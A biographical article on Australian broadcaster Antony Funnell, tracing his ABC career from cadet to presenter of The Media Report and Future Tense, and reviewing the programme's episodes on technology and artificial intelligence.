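# Antony Funnell: ABC Radio National journalist and presenter of Future Tense

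## From ABC cadet to presenter of The Media Report, 1986 to 2008

Antony Funnell is an Australian journalist and broadcaster who spent most of his career at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC), the national public broadcaster. Listeners know him mainly from Future Tense, a weekly half-hour programme and podcast on technological and social change, which he presented from January 2009 to December 2025. Before that he presented The Media Report, a weekly programme on the media industry. He won a Walkley Award, a leading national prize for journalism, for a radio documentary on the financial abuse of old people. Brisbane Writers Festival's *Antony Funnell*, a short biography, lists two books by him, the non-fiction *The Future and Related Nonsense* and the satirical novel *So Far, So Good*.

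The ABC dates from 1932 and runs television channels, local radio stations around the country and several national radio networks. Funnell's programmes went out on Radio National, a national talk network that grew out of a Sydney station that first broadcast in 1923. The network took its present name in 1985. For most of Funnell's time there, it filled much of its week with specialist programmes on subjects such as law, religion, health or the media, each with its own presenter. These programmes gave a journalist half an hour, sometimes a full hour, for a subject that a news bulletin would cover in a minute.

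Most of what is known about Funnell's early career comes from two interviews he gave: La Trobe University's *A talk with Antony Funnell* (2011), a podcast in which Matt Smith profiled working journalists, and Medianet's *Interview with award-winning Author and Broadcaster, Antony Funnell* (2022). A career summary that upstart, a journalism site at La Trobe, ran in early 2010 agrees with the interviews on the cadetship and the main ABC programmes. It is a weak check, since such summaries are usually based on a biography the speaker supplied, and it omits his years in aid work.

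### Cadet and reporter

Funnell enjoyed studying history, politics and philosophy at university but finished without having thought about a job. He told Medianet that journalism was in a sense an accident, though he already liked talking and performing and was curious about public affairs and international relations. He also read newspapers and listened to the radio, which he said most of his fellow students did not. He took a journalism course at the University of Queensland and eventually got a cadetship at the ABC, a newsroom job that trains beginners as they work. By 1986 he was a graduate cadet in radio news.

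That November Pope John Paul II toured Australia, and the ABC sent Funnell, the new cadet, to cover the visit with a senior reporter. The chief of staff proudly put Funnell in charge of the mobile phone, a suitcase with a satellite dish in it. He had to spend about ten minutes setting it up in a square and another ten lining up the dish before he could send his report. He told La Trobe University that broadcasting live without a landline seemed incredible to him at the time.

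His other memories of being a cadet are less fond. He saw what he called "ropey practices" in newsrooms, and in 2022 he cited them as a reason to be careful with the complaint that journalism used to be better. He thought standards were slipping and resources shrinking, but he doubted that standards had been so high to begin with.

From about 1989 Funnell worked for AM, PM and The World Today, the ABC's daily radio current affairs programmes. Reporters on these programmes turned stories from the day's news into packages of interviews and narration, and Funnell's mostly ran for five to seven minutes. The department was prestigious, but its equipment was old. It was one of the last parts of the ABC to get computers, at the end of 1990. Until then its reporters wrote on Remington typewriters with carbon copies and sent their introductions from state to state by telex.

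Until 1995 Funnell edited tape on reel-to-reel machines. He marked the start and end of the words he wanted to remove with a pencil, cut them out with a razor blade and stuck the two loose ends together. He thought the sound was far better than that of the cassettes the news reporters used. Within a couple of years of giving up this method, he was making all his stories digitally.

Funnell came to enjoy the competition. Reporters in the unit competed with one another for stories, and then with other outlets' reporters at press conferences, all to tight deadlines. He compared the stress to a drug, but after about six years he had had enough. He kept the habit of leaving himself out of the story for longer. His training in news and current affairs had taught him that a reporter's opinions don't matter, and in 2011 he still thought that was sound advice for journalism in general.

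### Television news and aid work

By 1996 Funnell was senior producer at Australia Television News, the news service of a satellite channel that the ABC then ran for overseas viewers. That year he spent about a month in Mongolia, where friends of his were living. He went for his own benefit, but he took a small video camera and came back with a couple of stories. Mongolia had given up one-party communist rule only a few years earlier and was changing fast, and Australian media hardly ever covered it.

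Funnell concluded from reporting of this kind that trends in another country are much easier to judge on the ground. In his view, journalists who cover a country from home depend on other people's experience of it, although they get better with practice at working out what is real. He thought it a great pity that news organisations had been shrinking their foreign bureaus, because the remaining correspondents had to meet the daily demand for stories. Correspondents in London or Jakarta, for example, spent their time in a studio there and had little left to go out and look.

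When the ABC looked likely to close Australia Television, which later passed to the commercial Seven network, Funnell took the chance to leave journalism. He joined CARE Australia, an aid charity, as media manager. He told La Trobe University that he had no burning ambition to work in aid, but that it interested him. He rose to director of external relations and handled many of the charity's overseas negotiations on marketing and external relations. He then did some work for AusAID, which was the Australian government's aid agency at the time.

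By then he was no longer sure that he wanted to be a journalist. He chose to continue because he liked telling stories, and journalism was a good way of doing so. When he went back, it was to Radio National and to longer programmes. He had wanted to do long-form work since his journalism course. In his view, the ABC was the only institution in Australia that still regularly made long-form broadcast journalism, and commercial stations offered very few openings to someone with his interests. He said he had stayed for that reason, not out of any great love for the ABC. In 2011, though, he noticed that small production companies had begun to make interesting podcasts.

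### The Background Briefing documentary

At Radio National, Funnell produced documentaries and current affairs stories for several programmes, including the environment programme Earthbeat, The Law Report and the breakfast show. The hardest was Background Briefing, the network's 58-minute documentary programme, whose regular reporters made an edition every six weeks. Funnell had spent years making packages of a few minutes and had only recently worked up to half an hour, so he found the step to an hour enormous. He found it difficult both to fill the time and to find material that deserved an hour and would keep people listening to the end. He thought it incredible that anyone could keep up that output for years.

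His prize-winning edition, "The Financial Abuse of the Elderly", dealt with old people whose relatives had abused them, sometimes in ways that those involved had not recognised as abuse. Funnell believed that the Australian media had given the subject little coverage until then. Personal stories gave the programme much of its strength, but he left out some of those he had collected. He saw it as a programme about rights and worried that too many stories would overpower that theme.

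Holding back cases was an unusual decision for a radio producer, but a defensible one. Listeners remember a person's story more easily than an argument, and an hour of cases of family cruelty might have upset them without making clear what rights an old person has when a son or daughter takes control of the money. But each case he held back was also evidence of how common the abuse was.

The documentary very probably won its Walkley in 2006. Smith gave that year in the interview, while La Trobe University's (2011) description of the podcast dated the story to 2005. The 2005 Walkley for a radio feature or documentary went to a different Background Briefing reporter, Paul Barclay, according to *Tim Palmer wins Gold Walkley ABC dominated awards night*, a report from the Australian radio trade site radioinfo. The next awards were held at the end of November 2006; radioinfo (2006) listed its story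 on the ceremony under 1 December. A documentary broadcast late in 2005 would have missed that year's judging and entered the 2006 round, which would explain the two dates.

Funnell was glad to win the prize but sceptical about awards in general. He told Smith that plenty of Australian journalism awards "aren't worth a cracker" and that people often win for something other than their best work. He liked the documentary but hoped it was not the best thing he had ever done. The award changed how journalists elsewhere saw him, but it drew little reaction inside Radio National, where many of his colleagues had won awards of their own.

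He also thought that the Walkleys had too many categories and were losing their impact. The awards began in 1956 with five categories, according to radioinfo's *ABC Radio's Peter Cave wins Walkley Award*. By the year of Funnell's prize there were 34, with more than 1,300 entries and 126 finalists, according to radioinfo's *Walkley finalists cover range of issues* (2006). Some of that growth follows the spread of journalism into television and online media. Funnell's own explanation was that news organisations were unsure of their future, and award nights helped journalists to feel that they were still relevant and moving forward.

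### The Media Report

Before Funnell joined The Media Report, Mick O'Regan was presenting it in May 2002, on Thursdays at 8.30 in the morning. The programme's web page, Radio National's *The Media Report* (2002), recommended it to people in the industry and anyone interested in the future of the media. Funnell took over between early 2006 and the middle of 2007. In early 2006 he was executive producer of Australia Talks Back, a Radio National talkback programme, according to upstart. By 2007 he was credited on The Media Report, where *On the record with Kirstie Parker* (Funnell and Davies, 2007) featured the journalist Kirstie Parker.

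The programmes from his first couple of years ranged widely. Around August 2007 he talked to the film and television producer Penny Chapman about a new federal scheme meant to revive Australian screen production. APO, an online library of Australian policy material, filed the item under the title "Another cut to film funding". Late that year, when President Pervez Musharraf imposed emergency rule in Pakistan and moved against private broadcasters, The Media Report interviewed Manan Ahmed, who wrote Chapati Mystery, a blog on the subcontinent. Ahmed warned that the crackdown was far from over.

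After the Australian election of November 2007, The Media Report examined the state of children's television and whether the new government would take up the losing Coalition parties' promise to fund an ABC children's channel. APO's *Antony Funnell*, a list of his work, includes that item, the Pakistan interview, and an interview with Wayne Garvie of BBC Worldwide, the BBC's commercial arm, about the company's plans to expand in Australia.

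Digital media took up a good deal of the programme's airtime. Funnell's items included a panel on the power of blogging, with managers from the online divisions of two newspaper groups, and a report on how the advertising industry was adapting to new forms of communication. APO's *Media Report* lists similar items without naming a presenter. One was about whether search engine optimisation, the practice of writing and arranging web pages so that they rank higher in search results, was turning journalists into marketers. Another was about why Australian radio networks were so keen on digital radio when the main commercial operator in Britain was scaling back.

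### Interviewing the ABC's own managers

Funnell believed The Media Report had to analyse and question changes in the media industry as well as report them. He told La Trobe University that, because the ABC is such a large part of the Australian media, it would be remiss not to question ABC executives just as the programme would question the head of a commercial company.

Mark Scott became managing director of the ABC in July 2006, and in October he presented new editorial policies that he said would set higher standards. The Media Report's *The ABC, the BBC and digital gateways* examined whether the policies would improve accountability and protect staff from vexatious claims of bias, or mostly create bureaucracy and discourage brave journalism.

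In the last year of The Media Report, Funnell interviewed three senior ABC executives. He spoke to the head of television about large changes in that field, and to the head of radio, whose division employed him, in an interview he remembered as combative. He also questioned Scott about the direction of the ABC. Funnell had recently interviewed the head of Fairfax, the newspaper company, so he asked himself how he would interview Scott if Scott ran Fairfax, and took that approach. The comparison came readily because Scott had been editor-in-chief of Fairfax's newspapers before he joined the ABC, as The Conversation's *Mark Scott on the future of your ABC* records.

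The rule is a good one because it gives an interviewer a standard from outside the ABC. But it can't remove the difference in power, since Scott, unlike the head of Fairfax, had a say over Funnell's next job. Funnell admitted that a journalist in that position is cautious, and that at the back of his mind he thought the interview was "probably a career-shortening thing to do". Funnell, who was in the middle of his career, mentioned Jonathan Holmes, who had taken over Media Watch, the ABC television programme that criticises the press and broadcasters. Holmes had said that he was near the end of his own career and so did not worry much about upsetting people in the profession or at the ABC.

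He thought the ABC was no worse than other employers in this respect. He said no organisation wants to hear criticism from inside, even if it has procedures for it and says it welcomes it, and he thought this was because people naturally dislike having their motives questioned.

When Smith asked whether he had ever hesitated over stories about ABC colleagues, Funnell answered that he probably had not hesitated enough, "which is possibly, why the program no longer exists". It is hard to know how seriously he meant this. Radio National dropped The Media Report from its 2009 schedule, but the same round of changes also removed the Religion Report and other specialist programmes, as listeners complained in Friends of the ABC's *Update April 2009* (2009). Unlike The Media Report, those programmes had not been interviewing the managing director about his plans for the ABC.

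## The launch, format and run of Future Tense, 2008 to 2025

In early October 2008, probably on Thursday the 9th, Funnell and his producer, Andrew Davies, learned by email that Radio National was dropping The Media Report. According to *The Internet Killed the Radio Star*, an article in the independent online magazine New Matilda, the email was brusque and came shortly after an edition had gone to air. The teams behind the Religion Report and the Sports Factor got the news in much the same way, with little or no warning. Executive producers had heard days earlier, at a briefing where the network manager, Jane Connors, reportedly called the changes "a modest refreshment of the schedule".

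Listeners learned of the decision on 15 October, when Stephen Crittenden, the presenter of the Religion Report, opened that morning's programme by attacking it. He said it would condemn Radio National to "even greater irrelevance". According to radioinfo, the ABC left his remarks out of the repeat and the podcast. It suspended him soon afterwards.

### The case for the cuts and the case against

The ABC explained that Radio National's audience was growing mainly online, and that staff and money had to move there too. Figures the network released with its new schedule showed that monthly podcast downloads averaged 765,000 in 2006, a year after it began podcasting, and 1.7 million over the first nine months of 2008, according to radioinfo's *ABC Radio National confirms 2009 broadcast schedule* (2008). The radio audience was aged 50 or older, and the online audience was younger. Connors promised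 that nobody would lose their job, and the ABC said a small number of positions would become online roles.

Radio National's podcast downloads did grow, but that is an odd reason to drop programmes. Most of the downloads were of its radio programmes, so cutting some would leave people less to download. Its downloads also grew more slowly than the rest of the ABC's, as its share of the corporation's podcast downloads fell from 55 to 50 per cent between 2006 and 2008.

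Money explains the decision better, although the managing director, Mark Scott, denied that budget cuts were behind the changes, as radioinfo's *RN specialist program changes not driven by budget cuts* reported. He was speaking at Senate Estimates, where senators question officials about public spending; the transcript from the Australian Senate (2008) records his appearance on 20 October. He also said Radio National would still run more than 40 specialist programmes in 2009. The following February he told the listeners' group Friends of the ABC that nobody had tried to cut the network's budget, but that its online work had to be funded from that budget. Both statements can be true, because without new funding, more work online meant less on air. The magazine New Matilda thought the managers had little choice about that, but blamed them for how they broke the news and for their "perplexing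 choices of what to axe".

Many of Crittenden's colleagues shared his worry about losing specialist programmes, even if they might have thought it unprofessional to say so on his own show. Programme makers strongly defended him at a well-attended staff meeting in Sydney later that month. In a statement reprinted in Overland's *ABC takes Axe to Radio National* (2008), Friends of the ABC counted ten programmes facing cuts and only one new one. The group feared that some specialist subjects would be diluted in general programmes or disappear.

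Listeners also questioned the ABC's evidence. In March 2009 an ABC executive wrote to Adrienne Shilling, a member of Friends of the ABC, that the changes met the needs of most of the audience. Shilling replied that the ABC's 2008 online survey had asked people how they wanted to receive programmes, not which programmes they wanted.

On 16 October, with the support of both the government and the opposition, the Senate passed a motion from Bob Brown, the leader of the Australian Greens, calling on the ABC to publish its reasons immediately. The full text appears in a Greens press release, *Senate questions ABC axing of Religion Report* (Hollo, 2008). Nearly all of it concerns the Religion Report, and it mentions the Media Report only once, in the list of programmes to be cut. The Media Report had fewer public defenders, though New Matilda argued that other outlets covered the media as a local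 industry, while Funnell's programme explored ideas about it.

Funnell later hinted that he lost The Media Report because of his reporting on the ABC, and the hint deserves some weight. The official reason explains why some programmes had to be cut, but not why this one was chosen. Replacing one weekly programme with another, in the same slot and with the same two people, can't have saved much.

It may have saved something, though. In 2009 Davies spent only three days a week on the new programme and the other two on Pool, an ABC website where members of the public shared their own photos, recordings and videos, which is the kind of shift the ABC had described. The managers also kept Funnell on air and gave him a say in what his next programme would be about, which suggests they were not punishing him. They did take away the duty to report on the ABC, and a manager tired of awkward interviews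 might have been glad of that. But the move online is the better-supported explanation, because the only evidence for such a motive is Funnell's own remark, and he said only "possibly".

Radio National revived The Media Report about three years later with a different presenter, Richard Aedy, then the presenter of Life Matters, according to Mumbrella's *Media Report returns to ABC Radio National after three years*. Funnell stayed with Future Tense, which had replaced it.

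### From the Future Report to Future Tense

In its 2009 schedule, Radio National gave The Media Report's Thursday morning slot to a programme with the working title "the Future Report". The name matched those of the Health Report and the Law Report, which aired at the same time on other days. The network planned for it to cover globalisation and communication technologies, and how societies, cultures, politics and economies were responding to them. By the launch, the network had renamed it Future Tense. Its later description was broader, a critical look at new technologies, new approaches and "new ways of thinking".

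Funnell helped to draw up the programme's brief, which he told La Trobe University was partly why it suited him. He thought too many journalists were becoming processors and distributors of information who passed on press releases, and he wanted to question such material and help people assess it. He told Medianet that the period around the launch was an exciting one for technology but "full of hype and spin", and he saw an opening for someone more sceptical.

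Funnell remembered the first episode, "The Internet President", as going out in the week of Barack Obama's inauguration as US president on 20 January 2009. But the new schedule started on Monday 26 January, and its first Thursday was the 29th. That date also fits a second early episode, "e-Australia", which *Radio National* (Landauer, 2009), a short post on the OpenAustralia Foundation's website, linked to on Thursday 5 February, a week later. Future Tense therefore very probably began on 29 January, a week later than Funnell remembered when he spoke about it almost fourteen years afterwards.

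### Making the programme

Funnell presented and co-produced Future Tense, and Davies produced it. About seven months after the launch, Davies described how they worked to Neerav Bhatt, a blogger and regular listener. He found stories in magazines, newspapers, podcasts and blogs, and by following people on Twitter, which had supplied three or four stories that year. He and Funnell also used the programme's Twitter account to discuss what they planned to cover and what they should ask.

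In those first months they interviewed well-known writers on technology, such as Chris Anderson, the editor of Wired, and the publisher Tim O'Reilly. One of Davies's favourite guests was P. W. Singer of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, who had written a book on robots in war. Another was Rhonda Hetzel, who lived in the small Queensland town of Landsborough and wrote a blog about simple living that had readers around the world. She talked on the programme about the rise of "frugal blogs".

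Davies was suspicious of big predictions. He thought most change would come in small steps, many of which people were already taking, and he saw the programme's early stories on biotechnology, urban planning and online government as examples of this. He also wanted to look into failed forecasts, particularly the paperless office. The programme returned to the subject in November 2024 with an episode called "Whatever happened to...?", about four projects that had never really caught on: Google Glass, solar roads, space tourism and the hyperloop, a scheme for sending passengers through tubes at very high speed. The podcast feed for ABC's *Future Tense* lists the episode's guests and subject.

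In its first year, people could hear Future Tense on Radio National or, overseas, on Radio Australia, the ABC's international service. They could also stream it live, download it or read a transcript. In 2010 it aired on Thursdays at 8.30 am, with a repeat on Fridays at 12.30 am, according to upstart. It later moved to Sundays at 10.30 am, according to a podcast guide by SmartCompany, a business news site. Radio National was still broadcasting it on Sundays in March 2025.

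The podcast reached people an Australian radio network would otherwise have missed. Funnell sometimes felt cut off from his audience when putting a programme together alone in a studio. He treasured a short email from a man in Slovenia who listened every week while walking his dog through the local forest.

ABC's *Future Tense* (2009), the programme's entry in Apple's podcast directory, lists 546 episodes, including repeats. That is well short of one a week over a run of almost seventeen years.

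Some episodes spent the whole half hour on one subject, and others covered several. One from November 2025 compared two planned megacities, Xiongan in China and Neom in Saudi Arabia, then discussed how brain research might help prevent wars. SmartCompany's guide mentions topics as varied as digital security, personal brands and how to make spaghetti bolognese. Funnell considered this broad brief the programme's real strength.

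Funnell and his colleagues usually worked several weeks ahead. Many guests lived overseas, and it took time to find an hour that suited everyone. He preferred people who had created or researched a new development to people who only commented on it. Publicists sent him many emails about inventions they called "the future of" one thing or another. Many also pitched stories that Future Tense had just covered, which frustrated him.

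Funnell was less interested in new products than in what people did with them. When people asked if he would cover the launch of the iPhone, he said no, because the mainstream media had already given it plenty of attention. He would cover how people used the phone and how they felt about it. The first iPhone went on sale in 2007, the year before Future Tense began, so he was either thinking of a later model or describing a habit he had brought from The Media Report. The approach also suited a programme made weeks in advance, which could not have broken the news of a launch.

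In early 2010 Funnell visited La Trobe University in Melbourne to start a joint project with its broadcast journalism class. The students were to design and develop segments for Future Tense as part of their assessment. The plan was to produce the best segments for a special edition in mid-2010.

### One episode, and Funnell's rule on opinion

Radio National first broadcast the episode "The danger of generational labelling" on 9 February 2025. It was about why labels such as "Gen Z", "Boomer" and "Millennial" are so popular when they have no basis in science.

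Four professors took part. Bobby Duffy, of King's College London, wrote The Generation Myth. Philip Cohen, a sociologist at the University of Maryland, had written an open letter about generational labels to the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation known for its opinion polls. David Costanza taught at the University of Virginia's business school, and Crystal Abidin, of Curtin University in Western Australia, studied internet cultures. The critics concluded that sorting people by generation is akin to astrology. Politicians, journalists and influencers find the labels irresistible, but the critics argued that the labels spread pseudo-science, divide people and can reinforce prejudiced stereotypes. The ABC linked to Cohen's letter and Pew's response.

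Funnell liked guests who had research of their own to talk about, and these four did. All were academics, though, and none sorted people by generation for a living, as a pollster or marketer might. Pew's side of the argument was available only as a link. The episode was about why generational labels are popular, so it could have used a guest who found them useful.

Funnell told La Trobe University in 2011 that he had a firm rule of keeping his opinions off the air. Because Future Tense explored ideas, he said, more of his personality came through than it would in a news programme, both in the script and in his exchanges with guests, and he thought the audience rather liked that. When a subject was contentious, he returned to a straight news approach. In either case, he saw his job as presenting various perspectives to listeners, who didn't need to worry about his own. He believed journalism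 needed both reporters and commentators, but with a clear line between them.

The rule is sensible, but it limits only what a presenter says, and a presenter also chooses the question and the guests. Funnell could have followed it strictly in the episode on generations and still left listeners certain which side had won. That is a small fault if the evidence is one-sided. On a more open question, the choice of guests probably does more for balance than the presenter's silence.

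A half-hour episode from September 2009 managed this better by interviewing both an advocate and a sceptic of "Government 2.0", the idea that governments could use the web to involve citizens in their work. Nicholas Gruen, who headed the Australian government's taskforce on the subject, set out his priorities and responded to doubts that the government would act on his findings. Professor Graeme Turner argued that enthusiasts for the web's democratic potential had lost their sense of perspective. Robertson-Dunn (2009) passed on the programme's summary of the two interviews in *Future Tense*, a message to an Australian mailing list.

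### The final episode

The last new episode, "A Future Tense retrospective", appeared in the podcast feed on 11 December 2025 GMT, which was the morning of Friday 12 December in Sydney. It covered how the future had looked in 2009, the main trends since then, and which predictions had come true. It also covered what the guests would caution people about in the years ahead.

There were ten guests, so each can have had only a few minutes. Several worked on technology and its effects: Mica Sifry, an American writer and editor; Neema Singh Guliani, a lawyer and policy expert; Cory Doctorow, a blogger and science fiction author; and Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell. Michael Mann, a climatologist, and James Dyke, who studies earth systems at the University of Exeter, covered the environment. The others were the philosophers Quassim Cassam and Laura D'Olimpio, Sven Brodmerkel of Bond University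 in Queensland, and a chatbot user whom the ABC identified only as Effy.

The ABC then added five old episodes to the feed, one a week from 18 December 2025 to 15 January 2026. The first was "Whatever happened to...?", followed by episodes on the social contract, the freezing of animal tissue and cells, civility, and generational labels.

Future Tense was one of several programmes that Radio National lost at about that time. Radio Today's *Global affairs, arts and science take centre stage on ABC Radio National* reported that the ABC's plans for 2026 promised more foreign affairs, a daily arts hour and a regular weekday slot for science. It also reported that the ABC had retired The Art Show, The Stage Show and Arts in 30 after two of its arts presenters decided to step away, but it did not mention Future Tense. MediaLand, then the network's media programme, was also due to end on 12 December,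 according to a forum member's summary of a column by the media journalist Tim Burrowes in the broadcasting forum thread *ABC Radio National*. No dependable source gives the ABC's reason for ending Future Tense or describes any work by Funnell since.

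## Artificial intelligence on Future Tense and Funnell's own views

Funnell kept his opinions off the air, so the best evidence of his views on technology comes from his books, an essay and his November 2022 interview with Medianet. The programme's episodes on artificial intelligence (AI) are better evidence of his guests' views than of his own.

### The books and the essay

ABC Books, an imprint of HarperCollins, published The Future and Related Nonsense in July 2012, when Future Tense was three and a half years old. The book is 286 pages long, according to the bookshop Readings' page, *The Future and #Related Nonsense* (2012). The publisher's page, HarperCollins' *The Future and #Related Nonsense*, lists crowdsourcing, alternative currencies and terraforming (making another planet fit to live on) among the topics Funnell set out to explain. He also looked at what had become of older promises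 about the future, including the paperless office, an interest he shared with Davies.

Funnell seems to have argued in the book that ordinary people can judge technology for themselves once somebody clears away the jargon. Christopher Testa, who interviewed him about it for the radio programme The Wire, described it as a chance for lay readers to consider whether people rely on technology too much and how far they can trust it. In promoting the book, HarperCollins stressed its humour, but also asked readers whether they suspected that Google knew "way too much" about them and advised them to "be curious, be positive, and embrace your inner sceptic".

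In *President Kennedy’s topper* (2016), an essay for the literary quarterly Griffith Review, Funnell described John F. Kennedy's inauguration as US president in January 1961. He wrote that nobody on earth symbolised the future as Kennedy did, and that Kennedy spoke that day of passing the torch to a younger generation. Yet the official photographs show Kennedy in a top hat, a black morning coat and grey striped trousers, clothes from a past he was telling Americans they had left behind. This is a good example for anyone who writes about the future, because forecasters tend to describe what will be new and forget how much of the old will remain.

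Funnell also contributed to the anthology Best Australian Science Writing 2013, according to Griffith Review's note about him. His novel with Ross Fitzgerald, So Far, So Good, follows a hapless professor and mocks universities, politics and the modern obsession with technology, according to *The funniest Grafton Everest novel yet* (2018) on Fitzgerald's website.

### Agency and neutral technology

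When Medianet asked Funnell about humanity's future relationship with technology, he said overuse was not the biggest worry. He was not sure that addiction to gadgets was as big a problem as many people think, and he pointed out that pens and clothes are technology too. He did see a problem with some addictions, especially to gambling, and with companies that use psychology to keep people on their sites for longer.

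Funnell was most concerned about the loss of agency, meaning that people were getting used to platforms and companies making choices for them. He gave the example of recommended content, where an algorithm leads people towards things it predicts they will like, simply because they have liked similar things before. He thought that people who stop making decisions find it harder to respond with resilience to the real challenges in the world.

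Overuse and loss of agency are harder to separate than this suggests. Someone who means to watch one video but watches ten because the site keeps starting the next has both overused the site and lost some agency. But it makes sense that Funnell worries more about loss of agency. In his terms, someone who spends all day on a phone doing things they chose to do has lost less than someone who spends twenty minutes a day reading whatever a feed selects and has stopped looking anywhere else.

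He blamed the way vested interests design and use technology, not the technology itself, "because technology is neutral". These two claims are hard to reconcile if "technology" means the finished product. A company that designs a feed to hold people's attention builds that aim into the product, so the feed will select items for the company's purposes even if the user has the best of intentions.

The claim is more convincing if it is about techniques. A method for predicting what someone will enjoy can help a library suggest books to a reader who asks, and it can help a video site keep a tired viewer up for another hour. The writer Cory Doctorow, the sole guest on Future Tense in July 2023, described a related change within a single company. He calls it "enshittification", the way online platforms get worse for their users as their owners squeeze more money out of them. *Explore every episode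 of the podcast Future Tense*, an online episode list, gives his examples, including an Amazon that feels more like a racket than an open shop and a Facebook so full of advertising that people can't find their friends' posts. Much of the underlying technology stayed the same while the owners changed what they used it for.

If that is what Funnell meant, he was right to say that technology is neutral, but its neutrality has little bearing on his worry, which is about products that reflect their designers' interests. If so, self-control can't be the whole remedy either, because the people he worried about had already handed over many of their choices. The platforms would have to change too, by their owners' decision or by law. Funnell proposed no particular rules in the interview, though he noticed that people were now having more relevant discussions about privacy and agency.

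He dated the change in attitudes to the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In March 2018, newspapers reported that the British political consultancy had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Journalists are meant to be sceptical anyway, Funnell said, but from then on "everyone began to view technology a bit differently". His own scepticism predated the scandal, so he was describing a change in other people, including other journalists. He had raised the question of what Google knew about people in his book six years earlier, and he had wanted Future Tense to be sceptical from the start.

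Funnell was still optimistic. He argued that people are always changing themselves and their surroundings, which is why they live on every continent, and he rejected the common view that they dislike change. He thought they object only to being sold a change that doesn't benefit them. Humanity's spread across the globe took many thousands of years, so it is weak evidence of how well a fifty-year-old copes with a new kind of workplace. His point about benefit matters more, because people can refuse a change that does them no good only if they still make their own decisions. His optimism therefore depends on people keeping the agency he feared they were losing.

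Medianet published the interview on 24 November 2022, six days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Funnell did not mention AI in it. His remarks about agency concern recommendation algorithms, though they would apply easily to a chatbot that drafts someone's letters or plans their week.

### AI and the end of the world, 2022 to 2024

The ABC published a short, unsigned description with most episodes. These descriptions are often sceptical in a way that sounds like Funnell, but other journalists made some of the episodes, such as Matt Smith's July 2025 report on South Korea and Rob Kelly's October 2025 report on housing. A wry phrase about AI in an episode description is therefore weak evidence of what Funnell believed.

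On 16 October 2022 the programme included an interview with the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill about his new book, What We Owe the Future. In it he argues for longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is one of the most important moral tasks of our time. He reasons that future people matter as much as those alive now, that there may be vastly more of them, and that what people do today can affect their lives. He considers AI important partly because those who control very capable systems might be able to entrench their values for a very long time. The half-hour programme also included two arguments against the complaint that modern adults behave like children. A month later Funnell told Medianet what a privilege it was to talk to a leading neurosurgeon one day and "an Oxford philosopher the next", and he may have been thinking of MacAskill.

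Two episodes in February 2023 were about what AI can produce. The first, "Deep Fakes and moral panic", offered a reality check on the fear that deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos or recordings, threaten democracy. It also covered research on how to detect them.

The second, a week later, was about ChatGPT. According to the ABC's description, detractors saw the beginning of the end of human creativity and a future of universal plagiarism, while calmer observers saw a sophisticated educational tool with significant flaws, which people should use judiciously. The ABC added that ChatGPT would probably force a rethink of how teachers assess students.

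Future Tense discussed human extinction and AI three weeks in a row in May 2023. On 7 May, the scientist Dirk Schulze-Makuch presented a revised version of his list, made more than a decade earlier, of nine plausible ways humanity could end. The episode also covered philosophers who argue that the planet would be better off without people, and the influence of Cold War doomsday scenarios on environmental thinking.

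The episode of 14 May was about anthropomorphism, the habit of treating non-human things as human. Effy, who was 22, had lost her best friend and romantic pen pal, a chatbot called Liam, who disappeared when its algorithms changed. Other users had lost human-like chatbots in the same way. The ABC presented the story as a warning against making technology too human. It also fits Funnell's worry about agency, because Effy had no say in the change that ended a relationship she valued. One person's story can't show how common such attachments are, but it does show that grief for a chatbot can be real. Effy returned for the programme's final episode. In November 2025 Future Tense also looked at people who turn to chatbots for advice and emotional support, with guests including the clinical psychologist Jill Newby and the data scientist Pratik Sachdeva.

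### Toby Walsh and the moratorium letter

On 21 May 2023 the programme ran a feature interview with Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, recorded at the Brisbane Writers Festival. It lasted more than 48 minutes, well over the usual length, and was about Walsh's decision not to sign an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had published in March. The letter called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The ABC summarised this as "a moratorium on the technology's further development", which is broader than what the letter proposed.

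The ABC noted that Walsh was no techno-utopian. He warned that the world risked repeating the mistake it made early in the century, when companies released social media without regulation. That view is consistent with refusing to sign, because the harm in his comparison came from releasing products to the public without rules, and a six-month pause in training would not by itself have produced any rules. Those who signed could reply that a pause would have given governments time to write some.

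Walsh was still pressing for tougher scrutiny of AI companies in 2026. Brookes (2026), in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*, reported that Walsh was disappointed that an Australian parliamentary committee on AI had not asked Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, "a few harder questions". When Walsh appeared before the committee on 21 October, its deputy chair, Senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why he had not supplied the questions himself.

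By June 2024 Future Tense had also made "The truth about AI – garbage in, garbage out", an episode of cautionary examples. Its guests included Guillaume Desjardins, who researches industrial relations at the Université du Québec en Outaouais. The ABC said that AI is not magic, though many people talk as if it were, and that using it can sometimes make matters worse. "Garbage in, garbage out" is an old saying among data scientists, meaning that bad data gives bad results. The ABC took it to mean that AI is "only as good as the person who deploys it", which is a different claim, because a careful person can still get poor results from a system trained on bad data. The ABC's claim also fits a program that answers one request at a time better than it fits AI agents that work for hours without supervision.

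### The last year of the programme

In June 2025 Future Tense discussed whether treaties could still contain dangerous weapons. Several European countries were turning away from the ban on landmines, while negotiators were struggling to regulate autonomous weapons, which use AI to find and attack targets without a human operator. The guests included two experts on the law of war, Sean Watts of the US military academy at West Point and Barry de Vries of the University of Giessen in Germany. They considered whether treaties signed in peacetime are always likely to be vulnerable in war. If countries drop an existing ban on a simple weapon once they feel threatened, a new ban on autonomous weapons, which are more useful, may not last either.

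Future Tense continued to cover many kinds of change while AI dominated technology news. From July to the final episode in December, the programme put out 24 episodes, including a few repeats, and four had AI in the title. At least as many were about the environment, covering sinking cities, the oceans, carbon taxes, decarbonisation and microplastics.

One July episode covered "mirror life", cells that synthetic biologists are working to build from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. Such cells would be immune from infection and could transform medicine, but some scientists want a moratorium on the research because they fear a catastrophe if the cells got out of control. The guests included two biologists, a philosopher and the head of a biotechnology company.

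Two August episodes were about AI at work. The first was about whether AI increases productivity. Jon Whittle, who ran the data science arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reviewed the latest research to establish which claims were true. The same episode covered falling literacy and problem-solving skills in many developed countries, and whether relying too much on technology might be part of the cause. The guests included Andreas Schleicher, the head of education at the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and Jovan Kurbalija of the Diplo Foundation. The programme also explored how magic realism, a literary style, might help people write better rules for AI.

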